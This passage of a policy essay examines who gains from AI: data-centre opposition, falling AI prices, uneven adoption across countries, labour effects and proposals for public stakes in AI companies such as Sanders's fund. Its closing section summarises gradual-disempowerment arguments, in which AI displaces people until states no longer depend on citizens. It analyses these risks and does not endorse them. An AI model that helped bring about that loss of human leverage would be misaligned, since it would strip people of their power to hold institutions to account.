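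### What delay costs

Some people think all this opposition is a mistake. President Trump said that communities that oppose data centres want to end up "backwards and poor", according to *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026). A more careful argument is that most of the people who lose from a delay have no part in the local decision. If AI makes medical research or legal advice cheaper, a shortage of computing power postpones that benefit for millions of people who live nowhere near the site. Construction workers lose jobs and school districts lose revenue. A general halt would also help the companies that already own data centres, since they could charge more if nobody else could build.

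Local opposition has not noticeably slowed AI, and construction is still growing, which weakens the argument. So far, particular developers and towns that gave up tax revenue have probably borne most of the cost of delay. A long national moratorium would be different, and its supporters would need to show that the safeguards they gained justified the delay.

So far, local opposition has mainly stopped, moved or modified projects. When it redistributes money, it does more to protect people from costs than to give them a share of profits. Saline's $14 million would be the same if OpenAI's revenue grew tenfold. A township controls the use of its land and can bargain over noise and fire engines, but it cannot tax an AI company's worldwide income. A developer who finds the terms too expensive can try another township, and a township's bargaining power falls sharply once the building is finished.

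States can ask more of companies than towns can, because they set electricity rules and are harder to avoid. Hinojosa wants Texas to stop approving data centres until the legislature, which meets in January 2027, passes what she calls "real protections" (Foxhall, *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*, 2026). Texans would gain more from a law that makes data centres pay for the power lines and plants they need than from another pause that expires after an election.

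## Who uses AI in rich and poor countries

The residents of Saline Township had to act together to win anything from a developer. But anyone with a phone and an internet connection can get help from AI on their own, often for free, so some optimists think AI itself makes ordinary people more powerful. A farmer in Malawi, for example, could ask a chatbot about a sick goat or the terms of a loan. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, more than 1.2 billion people had used AI tools in less than three years, which means AI spread faster than the internet, the personal computer or the smartphone.

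### What AI help costs

The falling price of AI is the most encouraging part of the evidence. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on an exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Across the five tests, the price of a given score has fallen about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year.

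The price of a given level of AI ability falls about 75-fold a year when that level is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up.

Readers of their article raised two good objections. One pointed out that real work also involves failed attempts and human checking, and those costs probably fall much more slowly. Another, Nils H. Lehr, noted that AI companies lose money, so investors may be subsidising the price. A subsidised price could rise again, which would hurt poor users most.

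Open-weight models give some protection against that. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each leading open-weight model's lag by finding when a public closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

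Few people could run such a model at home. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which would take up about 550 gigabytes of memory even when compressed, and an ordinary laptop has 16. Most users will have to rent access to it. But no single company can withdraw the model, and users can choose among sellers, as buyers of HIV drugs could once several Indian companies made them.

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists the model's price as $2 per million tokens it reads and $10 per million it writes. If someone asks it twenty questions a day, and it reads 50,000 tokens and writes 20,000 to answer them, the daily cost is 30 cents. Output per person is roughly $240 a day in the United States and $1.50 in Malawi, and a typical person in either country earns less than that.

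| Price of twenty questions | Share of $240 a day | Share of $1.50 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Now: 30 cents | 0.13% | 20% |
| In two years, falling 5-fold a year: 1.2 cents | 0.005% | 0.8% |
| In two years, falling 13-fold a year: 0.18 cents | 0.0007% | 0.12% |

If the faster decline continues, in two years a Malawian will pay about the same share of her income for this help as an American pays now. Even at the slower rate, she would pay less than 1 percent of her income.

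In Sierra Leone, a chatbot can cost less to use than web search. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studied 469 teachers there who sent a chatbot about 40,000 questions over 17 months. A thousand answers cost 30 cents, while loading a thousand web search results would have cost $2.41 in mobile data alone, because web pages are far larger than a chatbot's reply. Other teachers, who did not know which answers came from the chatbot, rated its answers as more helpful and more often correct than the search results.

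The price of a phone is a bigger obstacle. A $50 smartphone costs more than a month's income for someone living on $1.50 a day, and smartphone prices are not falling 13-fold a year.

### Use by country

Microsoft publishes the most frequent estimates of AI use around the world. It counts people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the reporting period. The figures below come from its *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) and *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Those for the latest quarter come from a Chinese news summary, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The Global North is roughly the rich countries, and the Global South is the rest.

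| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
| July–December 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between the Global North and South as widening, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed. People in the North were 1.75 times as likely as people in the South to use AI in early 2025 and 1.78 times as likely in mid-2026. Use is growing at nearly the same proportional rate in both groups, which is better than a widening gap suggests, but poorer countries show no sign of catching up.

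Microsoft estimates these numbers from data that its products send back, adjusting for differences in devices, internet access and population. This method probably works less well in countries where most people go online only by phone. It also counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who uses one all day.

The average for the South also hides how low use is in the poorest countries. World Bank economists Liu, Huang and Wang (2025) estimated in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* that 24 percent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with about 5 percent in middle-income countries and 0.7 percent in low-income ones. Using OpenAI's data, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that by May 2025 use was growing over four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones, though even very fast growth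 from such a low base can add few people.

Income does not fully explain why AI use differs between countries. In the first quarter of 2026, 23.1 percent of working-age South Africans used AI, according to IT-Online. That was slightly more than in Japan, which is several times richer, and almost twice the 12.4 percent that the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) reports for Thailand. In the next quarter, the United States ranked 21st, with 33 percent, while the United Arab Emirates had passed 70 percent.

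Language may be part of the reason, since many South Africans can use a chatbot in English. Microsoft credits better Japanese-language models with some of Japan's recent growth in AI use. Poor language support also raises the price for people who pay by the token. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov et al., 2023) found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Newer models have narrowed this difference, but writing in Amharic may still cost more than writing in English.

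Many people cannot get online. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated in *Facts and Figures 2025* that 94 percent of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 23 percent in low-income countries. Roughly 700 million people have no electricity. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also identifies shortages of skills, data and good management as obstacles, and recommends "small AI", meaning cheap tools for one task in a local language. A small model that runs on a phone would avoid some of these problems, but people would still need electricity to charge the phone.

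Even people with good internet connections cannot always use the best models. Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached today's public benchmark scores earlier with private models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model was skilled at hacking and Anthropic wanted them to be able to fix their software first. This was a reasonable precaution, and Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale two months later. But the company chose who got access first, and people not on its list had no say in the decision.

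### What happens when people get access

Early experiments suggested that AI helps less skilled people most. Marciniak summarises one by Noy and Zhang (2023), who gave writing tasks to 453 college-educated professionals. Those with ChatGPT finished 40 percent faster, and graders rated their work 18 percent better. The weakest writers gained the most. In the study of 5,172 customer support agents, beginners and less skilled agents also improved most, while the most skilled worked slightly faster but in some cases did slightly worse work.

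AI widened the gap between strong and weak small businesses in an experiment in Kenya. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave 640 business owners either a standard business guide or access over WhatsApp to an adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4. After several months, the AI adviser had made no difference on average. Owners whose businesses had been doing well at the start did 15 to 20 percent better, depending on the version of the paper, while those who had been struggling did 8 to 10 percent worse. The struggling owners may have asked about harder problems or been worse at choosing which advice to follow.

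These studies probably found different results because the tasks differed. A support agent gets a suggested reply to a particular customer and can send it with little change. A shopkeeper who asks how to increase sales may get ten sensible ideas, of which three would suit her street and one would use up her savings. She needs good judgement to benefit, and people with less of it may end up worse off than if they had never asked.

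In schools, the benefits of AI depend a lot on the support adults provide with it. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, ran an after-school programme in Nigeria in which randomly chosen secondary students practised English with a GPT-4 chatbot. After six weeks, their English scores were 0.23 standard deviations higher than those of students outside the programme, a large effect for such a short course. But the other students had no extra lessons, so the result reflects the additional hours, working computers and a teacher's guidance as well as the chatbot. Students who were already doing well gained more.

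Access without such guidance can do harm. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly. When they later took an exam without it, they scored 17 percent lower than classmates who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented this loss. A poor student with a free chatbot and no tutor is more likely to get the ordinary version.

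The most encouraging recent result for poor people comes from a study in which clinicians, rather than patients, used AI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) examined 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients did not report clearly better recoveries, and OpenAI, whose model the tool used, helped run the study. Still, patients benefit from a correct diagnosis, and they did not need a smartphone or skill at questioning a chatbot to get one.

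### Better work at the same pay

These experiments measure how well people do a task, which is a poor guide to what they will earn. The early studies compared people who had AI with people who did not. Most of the advantage of having AI disappears once everyone in a trade has it.

Suppose a translator in Nairobi charges $20 for a document that takes her four hours, so she earns $5 an hour. With AI she needs only one hour. If she is the only translator with the tool, she can keep her price and earn $20 an hour. But her competitors can get the same tool for a few cents, and some of them would accept the $5 an hour they earn now. Competition pushes the price of a document towards $5. At that price, her clients save $15 a document and she earns $5 an hour, as she did before AI.

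| | Before AI | Only she has AI | All translators have AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per document | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Price per document | $20 | $20 | $5 |
| Her hourly pay | $5 | $20 | $5 |
| Client's saving | None | None | $15 |

The translator also needs four times as many orders to fill her working day. She loses work if cheap translation doesn't create enough new demand, or if clients use the AI without her. As her skill becomes less scarce, she faces a problem similar to that of the handloom weavers of the 1790s, whose trade anyone could learn.

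She does gain as a customer of other people's AI. She may get cheaper legal advice, better schooling for her children and fewer mistakes at the clinic, and none of this depends on her bargaining power. These could turn out to be the largest benefits of AI for poor people. But they are absolute gains, and they would not help her claim more if most of the money went elsewhere.

Cheap information can strengthen a weaker party when the stronger one already has it. An employer with a lawyer knows the legal minimum wage, and his cleaner can learn it from a chatbot. She gains even if he uses a chatbot too, because he already knew the wage. She still needs a labour inspector or a court that will enforce the law, and she has to be able to risk her job by complaining.

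In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had AI models haggle over consumer goods as buyers and sellers, and the stronger models got better deals. Someone negotiating with a free model three months behind the best one could therefore be at a disadvantage against someone using the best one, even if the free model is good by last year's standards.

Some companies may also get more from the same tools than others. Marciniak cites Babina and colleagues (2024), who found that American firms that invested more in AI grew faster, but that the gains went mainly to firms that were already large. That research covers AI from before chatbots, and cheap subscriptions may help small firms more. Large firms will still have more data and more customers to use the tools on.

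### When the work is an export

Most of the agents in the call centre study worked in the Philippines, for clients in rich countries. AI made the agents 15 percent more productive and improved their written English, which should make Filipino workers more attractive to foreign companies. But if the number of customer problems stays the same, a company whose agents all become 15 percent more productive needs 13 percent fewer of them.

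AI that handles most calls without a person would be much worse for the Philippines. American companies send work to Manila because wages are lower there, but AI costs the same wherever they use it. Poor countries have often grown richer by selling labour to rich ones, as Bangladesh did by making clothes, and call centres were supposed to let them do the same with services.

Companies' own reports on this are mixed. In 2025 Marc Benioff, the head of the American software company Salesforce, said that AI had let it cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that AI was doing the work of 700 agents, but a year later it began hiring people again because service quality had suffered. Models have improved a great deal since then, so Klarna's reversal offers little reassurance that support jobs are safe now.

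The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.8 million people in 2024 and earned $38 billion, roughly 8 percent of the country's output. If it lost a tenth of its business and the workers found no other work, the country would lose $3.8 billion a year, or about $33 for each of its 115 million people. Cheap AI could easily be worth more than $33 a year to the average Filipino, in which case the country as a whole would gain.

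That would be little comfort to the 180,000 people who had lost their jobs. They can vote, and their government could help them by taxing those who gained. But much of the money that used to pay their wages would go to foreign clients and the companies that own the AI, which the Philippines would find much harder to tax.

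## Proposals for the public to own part of the AI companies

The Philippines would find it hard to tax an American AI company, but any government with money to spare can buy shares in one. Norway has done so through its oil fund, whose largest holdings include Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, so every Norwegian indirectly owns a small part of these companies. In 2026 American politicians and AI executives proposed giving the American public a stake too. The most ambitious plan came from Senator Bernie Sanders, whose office cites Norway and Alaska as precedents.

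### How Norway saves its oil money

Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent, owns part of many oil fields directly and holds about two-thirds of the oil company Equinor. Income from all three goes into a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that a state owns on behalf of its public. The fund invests only abroad, partly to keep oil money from overheating the Norwegian economy. In mid-2026 it had 72.1 percent of its money in shares and most of the rest in bonds, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments*.

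Norway's oil fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026 (NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026)). That is about 3.9 million kroner, or roughly $400,000, for each of the country's 5.6 million people. In the first half of 2026 the fund earned 1,753 billion kroner on its investments, far more than the 89 billion in new oil money it received from the state.

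Norway's government spends money from the fund on public services rather than sending cheques to citizens. Since 2017 it has aimed to use about 3 percent of the fund in an average year. The fund earned 4.3 percent a year between 1998 and 2025, after inflation and costs (Norges Bank Investment Management's *Key figures*), so it can last indefinitely at that rate of spending. Three percent of the fund is now about 660 billion kroner a year, or roughly $12,000 per person.

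Norway's fund also avoids running the companies it invests in. Its rules limit it to 10 percent of any company's voting shares.

### What Alaska pays its residents

Alaska's constitution requires the state to put at least 25 percent of its oil royalties and some related income into the Alaska Permanent Fund. Voters created the fund in 1976, and since 1982 the state has paid a yearly dividend to nearly everyone who has lived there for a full calendar year, including children. The fund held $83 billion in September 2025, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025).

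| Year | Dividend per person |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $3,284 |
| 2023 | $1,312 |
| 2024 | $1,702 |
| 2025 | $1,000 |
| 2026 | $1,200 |

Alaska's 2026 Permanent Fund payment of $1,200 was due to go to more than 600,000 people (Sabbatini, *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*, 2026). It includes $200 of energy relief (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026). The other $1,000 matches the 2025 dividend, which was the lowest ever after adjusting for inflation.

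The dividend does not seem to have made Alaskans stop working. Jones and Marinescu (2018), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had similar employment before 1982. The dividend had no clear effect on the share of Alaskans with jobs, though the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Some people may have cut their hours while others found work in the shops where Alaskans spent the money. But few people could live on $1,000 or $2,000 a year, so the study is weak evidence about how people would respond to a payment large enough to replace a wage.

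Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend has also reduced poverty. *Permanent Fund Dividends and Poverty in Alaska* (Berman and Reamey, 2016) estimated that it kept 15,000 to 25,000 people a year above the poverty line, or about 2 to 3 percent of the state's population.

Alaskans have fought over the dividend since oil prices fell in the mid-2010s. Until 2016, a formula set the payment based on the fund's average earnings over five years. That year Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money to help close a budget gap. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to restore the full dividend and repay what people had missed, but the legislature did not agree. The formula remains in state law, but lawmakers ignore it. In 2024 it would have paid $3,500, about twice the actual dividend, according to State Senator Bill Wielechowski, quoted in the Juneau Empire. That April the state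 House rejected a constitutional amendment to guarantee the payments.

Lawmakers had a good reason to want the money, because Alaska has no income tax and the fund now pays for 50 to 60 percent of the state's operations in an ordinary year. But cutting the dividend takes the same amount from everyone, so a $1,000 cut takes 10 percent of a $10,000 income and only 0.5 percent of a $200,000 income. Residents' votes gave them some protection, as no government has abolished the dividend in 44 years, and since 2020 lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years.

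### How Sanders would move half the stock

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the Senate on 18 June 2026. It covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, the chips and equipment inside them, advanced robotics, or AI models above a certain size. Both OpenAI and Nvidia would therefore have to give up stock.

Each company would issue new shares to a public fund until the fund owned half the company. A company with 1,000 shares would create another 1,000. Someone who owned 100 of the original shares would keep them, but their stake would fall from 10 percent to 5 percent. The company would pay no cash. The fund would own half of every class of share, so a founder could not keep control through shares that carry extra votes.

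Companies with other businesses would first have to split off their AI operations within 90 days. That deadline seems unrealistic. AT&T took two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in 1982, and a local telephone company is easier to separate than the AI inside a search engine.

Sanders describes the transfer as a one-time tax, but under the bill's text it would apply again whenever a company issued more shares, including to its staff. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the first transfer, with the fund and private owners each holding half. It then sells investors $10 billion of new shares.

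| | Before | After investors put in $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Public fund | $50 billion | $55 billion |
| Earlier private owners | $50 billion | $45 billion |
| New investors | – | $10 billion |

The fund gains $5 billion at the earlier owners' expense, without paying anything. In effect, the government takes half of any money a company raises by selling shares. Companies could borrow instead, but a young company with large losses cannot borrow cheaply. This provision could slow AI investment more than the first transfer, which would take value from existing owners but would not reduce the company's cash.

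A seven-member commission would control the fund's votes. The president would choose the members from lists drawn up by the leaders of the House and Senate, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission would elect as many directors as the fund's shares allowed. Those directors would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this cost the other owners money. The commission would publish its votes every quarter.

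Half the votes would be enough to block most decisions that need shareholders' approval. Sanders told reporters that the commissioners could work to stop decisions that cause widespread job losses, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Under the bill, the president could dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. But in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of other independent boards who had similar protection while they challenged their dismissals, so a future president might be able to replace commissioners because of how they voted.

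### Whether the fund could pay $1,000

The proposed AI sovereign wealth fund would start with about $7 trillion of stock and could pay more than $1,000 a year to everyone in America, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The bill lets Congress spend up to 5 percent of the fund a year, less its running costs. The payment fits this limit, since $1,000 for each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States would cost $340 billion, or 4.9 percent of $7 trillion.

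Finding cash for the payouts is a bigger problem. The bill forbids any payout that would require the fund to sell stock. Sanders said the money would come from dividends, but he acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. The large American companies in the S&P 500 pay a little over 1 percent of their market value in dividends each year. At 1.2 percent, a $7 trillion fund would collect $84 billion a year, or $247 per person.

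The fund's directors could press profitable companies to pay higher dividends. But private shareholders would get the same dividend on their half, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion to give the fund $350 billion. That total is roughly what the whole S&P 500 paid in dividends in 2025, and paying it would leave AI companies with much less to spend on chips and research.

| Value of the fund | Per person at 5% | Per person at 3%, Norway's rate | Per person at 1.2%, typical dividends |
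|---|---|---|---|
| $14 trillion | $2,059 | $1,235 | $494 |
| $7 trillion | $1,029 | $618 | $247 |
| $3.5 trillion | $515 | $309 | $124 |

If share prices halved, the payment allowed under the 5 percent limit would halve too. Keeping the payment at $1,000 would take 9.7 percent of the smaller fund each year. Households would feel the fall quickly because the bill bases each year's limit on the fund's average value over that year. A five-year average, like the one in Alaska's old formula, would make payments fall more gradually.

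The bill does not guarantee anyone $1,000, or any payment at all. Congress would decide how much money to release each year, and could use it for "direct payments to the American people" or for health care, education, housing and the environment. The bill has no rule on who would qualify for payments, so Congress could include or exclude children, prisoners and immigrants who are not citizens. Alaska's legislature has similar freedom, and it chose to pay residents less when it needed money for services. Americans might well prefer services too, but then they could not rely on getting a payment.

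Even the full $340 billion is only roughly a tenth of what American workers would gain each year if labour's share of income returned to its 1960 peak.

### What Trump, OpenAI and Amodei want

President Trump also likes the idea of public stakes. In June 2026 he told reporters that AI companies could give pieces of themselves to the public, so that "the American public essentially becomes a partner". Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) attributes his interest more to an eye for profit than to populism. His administration already held stakes in roughly 20 companies, including Intel, by the Cato Institute's count in Fortune (2026). It often got them in exchange for federal money that companies were originally meant to receive without giving up a stake.

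The government owns those stakes and does not have to pass any profit on to citizens. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed for giving the public shares in AI companies.

OpenAI had proposed a Public Wealth Fund two months earlier, in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The paper recommends giving every citizen a stake in growth from AI through a fund that invests both in AI companies and in the firms that use their products. But it leaves the AI companies and policymakers to work out where the money would come from, in a passage that NOTUS quotes in *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. The paper describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". Eryk Salvaggio criticized the paper in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*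 (2026).

In July, the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was floating the idea that leading AI companies should each give 5 percent of their equity to an American sovereign fund (summarised in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). At the $850 billion valuation in Stan's article, OpenAI's contribution would have been worth $42.5 billion, or $125 per American. If the fund paid out 5 percent of that a year, each person would get about $6. If companies worth $14 trillion in total all took part, the annual payment would be about $103.

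Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, prefers taxes. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* first recommends wage insurance, retraining and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. If AI permanently reduces demand for labour, he expects a large part of the workforce to need long-term income support. The government could pay for a universal basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax. He also mentions universal capital accounts, which would give people their own investments. Sanders's bill lists Anthropic among the supporters of a sovereign wealth fund, but the essay does not propose one.

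| Plan | Where the money would come from | What Americans would get | Who would vote the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders | Half the stock of large AI companies | Payments or services, as Congress decides | A seven-member commission |
| Trump | Stakes of unstated size | Undecided | Undecided |
| OpenAI | Undecided, reportedly 5% of each company | A share of the fund's returns | Undecided |
| Amodei | Taxes on AI companies or capital gains | Income support, if lasting job losses are large | No public shares |

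In Britain, the Labour MP Liam Byrne has argued for a national fund that would give ordinary people a share of the country's capital. Britain could not easily copy Sanders's method for AI, because most of the leading companies are American and Google owns Britain's best-known AI laboratory, DeepMind, so a British fund would have to buy most of its AI shares. Under Norway's 3 percent spending rule, the fund would need about £230 billion to pay each of Britain's 69 million people £100 a year.

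### A government that owns what it regulates

Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the conflict between owning AI companies and regulating them. If Congress passed a safety law that lowered the value of AI companies by 10 percent, the most each American could receive under Sanders's plan would fall by about $103 a year. Sanders also wants to halt the construction of AI data centres, and his fund would give voters a reason to oppose the halt.

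His answer is to make the fund's directors put safety and workers ahead of profit. That could work inside the companies, but Congress writes the laws, and it would be relying on the same companies for up to $350 billion a year.

Norway reduces the conflict by having one ministry hold its Equinor shares and another oversee drilling, and by spreading its oil fund across thousands of foreign companies. The diversified fund OpenAI suggests would also reduce it. If AI companies made up a tenth of the fund, a 10 percent fall in their value would lower the fund's value by only 1 percent. But a diversified fund would have much less say over AI, and Sanders wants the public to be able to refuse potentially harmful AI developments as well as profit from successful ones.

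### Bubbles, losses and who bears them

AI companies' share prices might already be too high. Sanders's office says that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses, not the government. This is true in the sense that taxpayers would not have paid for the stock. The bill also bars the fund from bailing out AI companies, although Congress could still rescue them with other money.

But people can lose income from an asset they got for free. A family of four that had come to rely on $4,000 a year would lose about $2,000 if prices halved. The crash would probably put people out of work at the same time, and reduce the tax revenue that pays for unemployment benefits. A public stake in AI protects people best if AI replaces their work and makes its owners rich, and much less if AI companies turn out to be worth little.

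### Taking shares without paying for them

Sanders justifies the transfer by arguing that AI companies built their models from books, code, art and conversations by people they did not pay. That is a reasonable argument for some public claim on the profits, but it does not explain why the share should be half. It also applies poorly to chipmakers, since Nvidia did not need this material to design its processors.

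Shareholders would call the plan expropriation. The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property. Sanders's bill treats the transfer as an excise tax, and courts would have to decide whether it is one.

Most of the loss would fall on rich people, because the wealthiest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of household-held shares. Some would fall on ordinary savers. A worker with $50,000 in a retirement account, a quarter of it in AI companies the bill covers, would lose $6,250. She would need more than six annual payments of $1,000 to make up the loss, while someone with no savings would gain from the first payment.

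Policy analysts told The Center Square that the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive work abroad. Under the bill, a company that moved its legal home overseas would still count as American if its management stayed mainly in the United States along with, for example, at least a quarter of its staff. This would not stop investors from backing a new company in Canada.

Investors would also have to believe that the government would stop at half. Like the poor in 19th-century Britain, they would be relying on a promise they could not enforce. Investors in other industries might wonder whether their companies would be next.

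### What the companies get out of it

Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be willing to give away stock as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. A government that owned 5 percent of OpenAI would have a financial reason to buy its products, resist strict rules and keep it from going bankrupt.

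This objection is more serious for a small stake than for a large one. Sanders's plan would at least give the public half the votes and perhaps pay each person hundreds of dollars a year. Five percent of OpenAI would pay each American about the price of a sandwich, and the company might gain a powerful protector in return. A ban on bailouts and a rule that the fund cannot influence government contracts would make such a deal safer. If the companies lost interest under those conditions, it would be fairly clear that they had wanted the deal for the protection.

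### Why not just tax the profits

The American government already takes 21 percent of corporate profits in tax, which resembles owning about a fifth of every company without voting rights. Suppose an AI company makes $100 billion before tax. It pays $21 billion in tax, and a 5 percent public stake has a claim on $3.95 billion of the remaining $79 billion. Raising the tax rate from 21 to 25 percent would bring in about the same amount, an extra $4 billion. The government would collect the higher tax even if the company paid no dividends, and it would not need to set up a new fund or commission or worry about the share price.

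A tax on profits has two weaknesses. A company with no profits would pay nothing, so the public would wait for its share while investors were already selling their stock for billions. Amodei's other suggestion, a higher tax on capital gains, would reach many of those investors. Companies can also move profits to countries with lower taxes, but they would find it harder to hide half their stock.

A future Congress could cut a tax or sell the fund's shares by passing an ordinary law. Alaska's voters gave their fund stronger protection by writing it into the state constitution, but they protected only the savings, not the dividend. Ordinary taxes look like the better tool for raising money. A public stake makes more sense for someone who, like Sanders, wants votes inside the companies.

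### People outside the United States

Sanders's bill is based on the claim that AI draws on "humanity's collective intelligence" and that the wealth it creates must benefit humanity. But the bill would pay only Americans, so a Kenyan whose writing helped to train a model would get nothing. Foreign shareholders in American AI companies, including Norway's oil fund and many pension savers, would lose half the value of their stake.

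OpenAI's fund would serve "every citizen", and Trump has spoken only of the American public. Amodei says more about other countries. He proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips, spread AI's economic benefits among its members and approve new medicines faster. He also thinks coordination could help benefit developing countries, but he does not commit a specific sum or give those countries a claim on AI companies' profits.

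Even a small claim of this kind could matter. One percent of a $350 billion payout is $3.5 billion, more than twice what international donors cut from HIV funding in 2025. But a future government could stop such payments as suddenly as Trump froze HIV aid.

### How far the plans had got by December 2026

None of these plans had become law by early December 2026. In June, Roll Call judged that Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won control in November, but the bill expires when the old Congress ends in early January, so Sanders would have to introduce it again. Trump could still veto it, even though he likes the idea of a public stake, because it would create a commission that controls half of every large AI company.

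Public opinion is more favourable. In a July 2026 poll, nearly seven in ten Americans backed a transfer of AI companies' stock. That support might fall once people heard about the effect on their retirement accounts. Even very popular changes often fail to become law, as Gilens and Page found.

A small voluntary stake looks easier to get than the half that Sanders proposed, because the companies might agree to it and Trump might sign it. The talks about a 5 percent stake had produced no publicly known deal by December. Congress would still have to decide who received the money.

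## Whether this power survives if AI can do most work

Plans for a public stake in AI companies depend on a government willing to adopt them and keep paying. In the past, governments and employers had practical reasons to share with ordinary people. General Motors needed the men who occupied its plants in Flint, Hollywood studios needed scripts, and states needed people to pay taxes, fight wars and run offices. If AI can do nearly all of this work, the history of cotton mills and car plants may be a poor guide to who will benefit.

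Barak's critics can therefore accept that people in rich democracies have power today, as long as they deny that people will keep it once nobody needs their work.

### How people could stop being needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that people influence the economy and the state partly on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and partly by being needed. A government that wants engineers and taxpayers has a reason to build schools. A general who wants soldiers to obey him has to avoid outraging their families. If AI makes people unnecessary, the influence that comes from being needed disappears, and Kulveit and colleagues expect votes and strikes to lose force as well.

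Ordinary people could lose this power without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human managers may lose customers to one that does not, and a government with a human army will worry about a rival that has automated its own.

Drago and Laine (2025) compare AI to oil in *The Intelligence Curse*. A government that relies on oil revenue has little to gain from educating its citizens. Drago and Laine expect a government that relies on AI revenue to neglect its citizens for the same reason.

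| Step | Kulveit and colleagues | Drago and Laine | Reply that denies this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | AI outcompetes people in business, culture and government | AI replaces staff from the bottom of each company upwards | Some work has to be human |
| Income | Money stops flowing mainly to workers | Companies and governments earn their money from AI | Competition or early shared ownership spreads the gains |
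| Incentives | States stop depending on citizens | Investing in people no longer pays | Voters can dismiss a government whether or not they have jobs, as pensioners do |
| Resistance | AI makes protest easier to prevent | AI helps rulers spot threats | Courts and elections that already exist can hold |
| Result | People permanently lose influence | Most people lose both income and power | – |

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would not solve the problem, because people living on government payments would no longer have economic leverage over the government, which would gain leverage over them.

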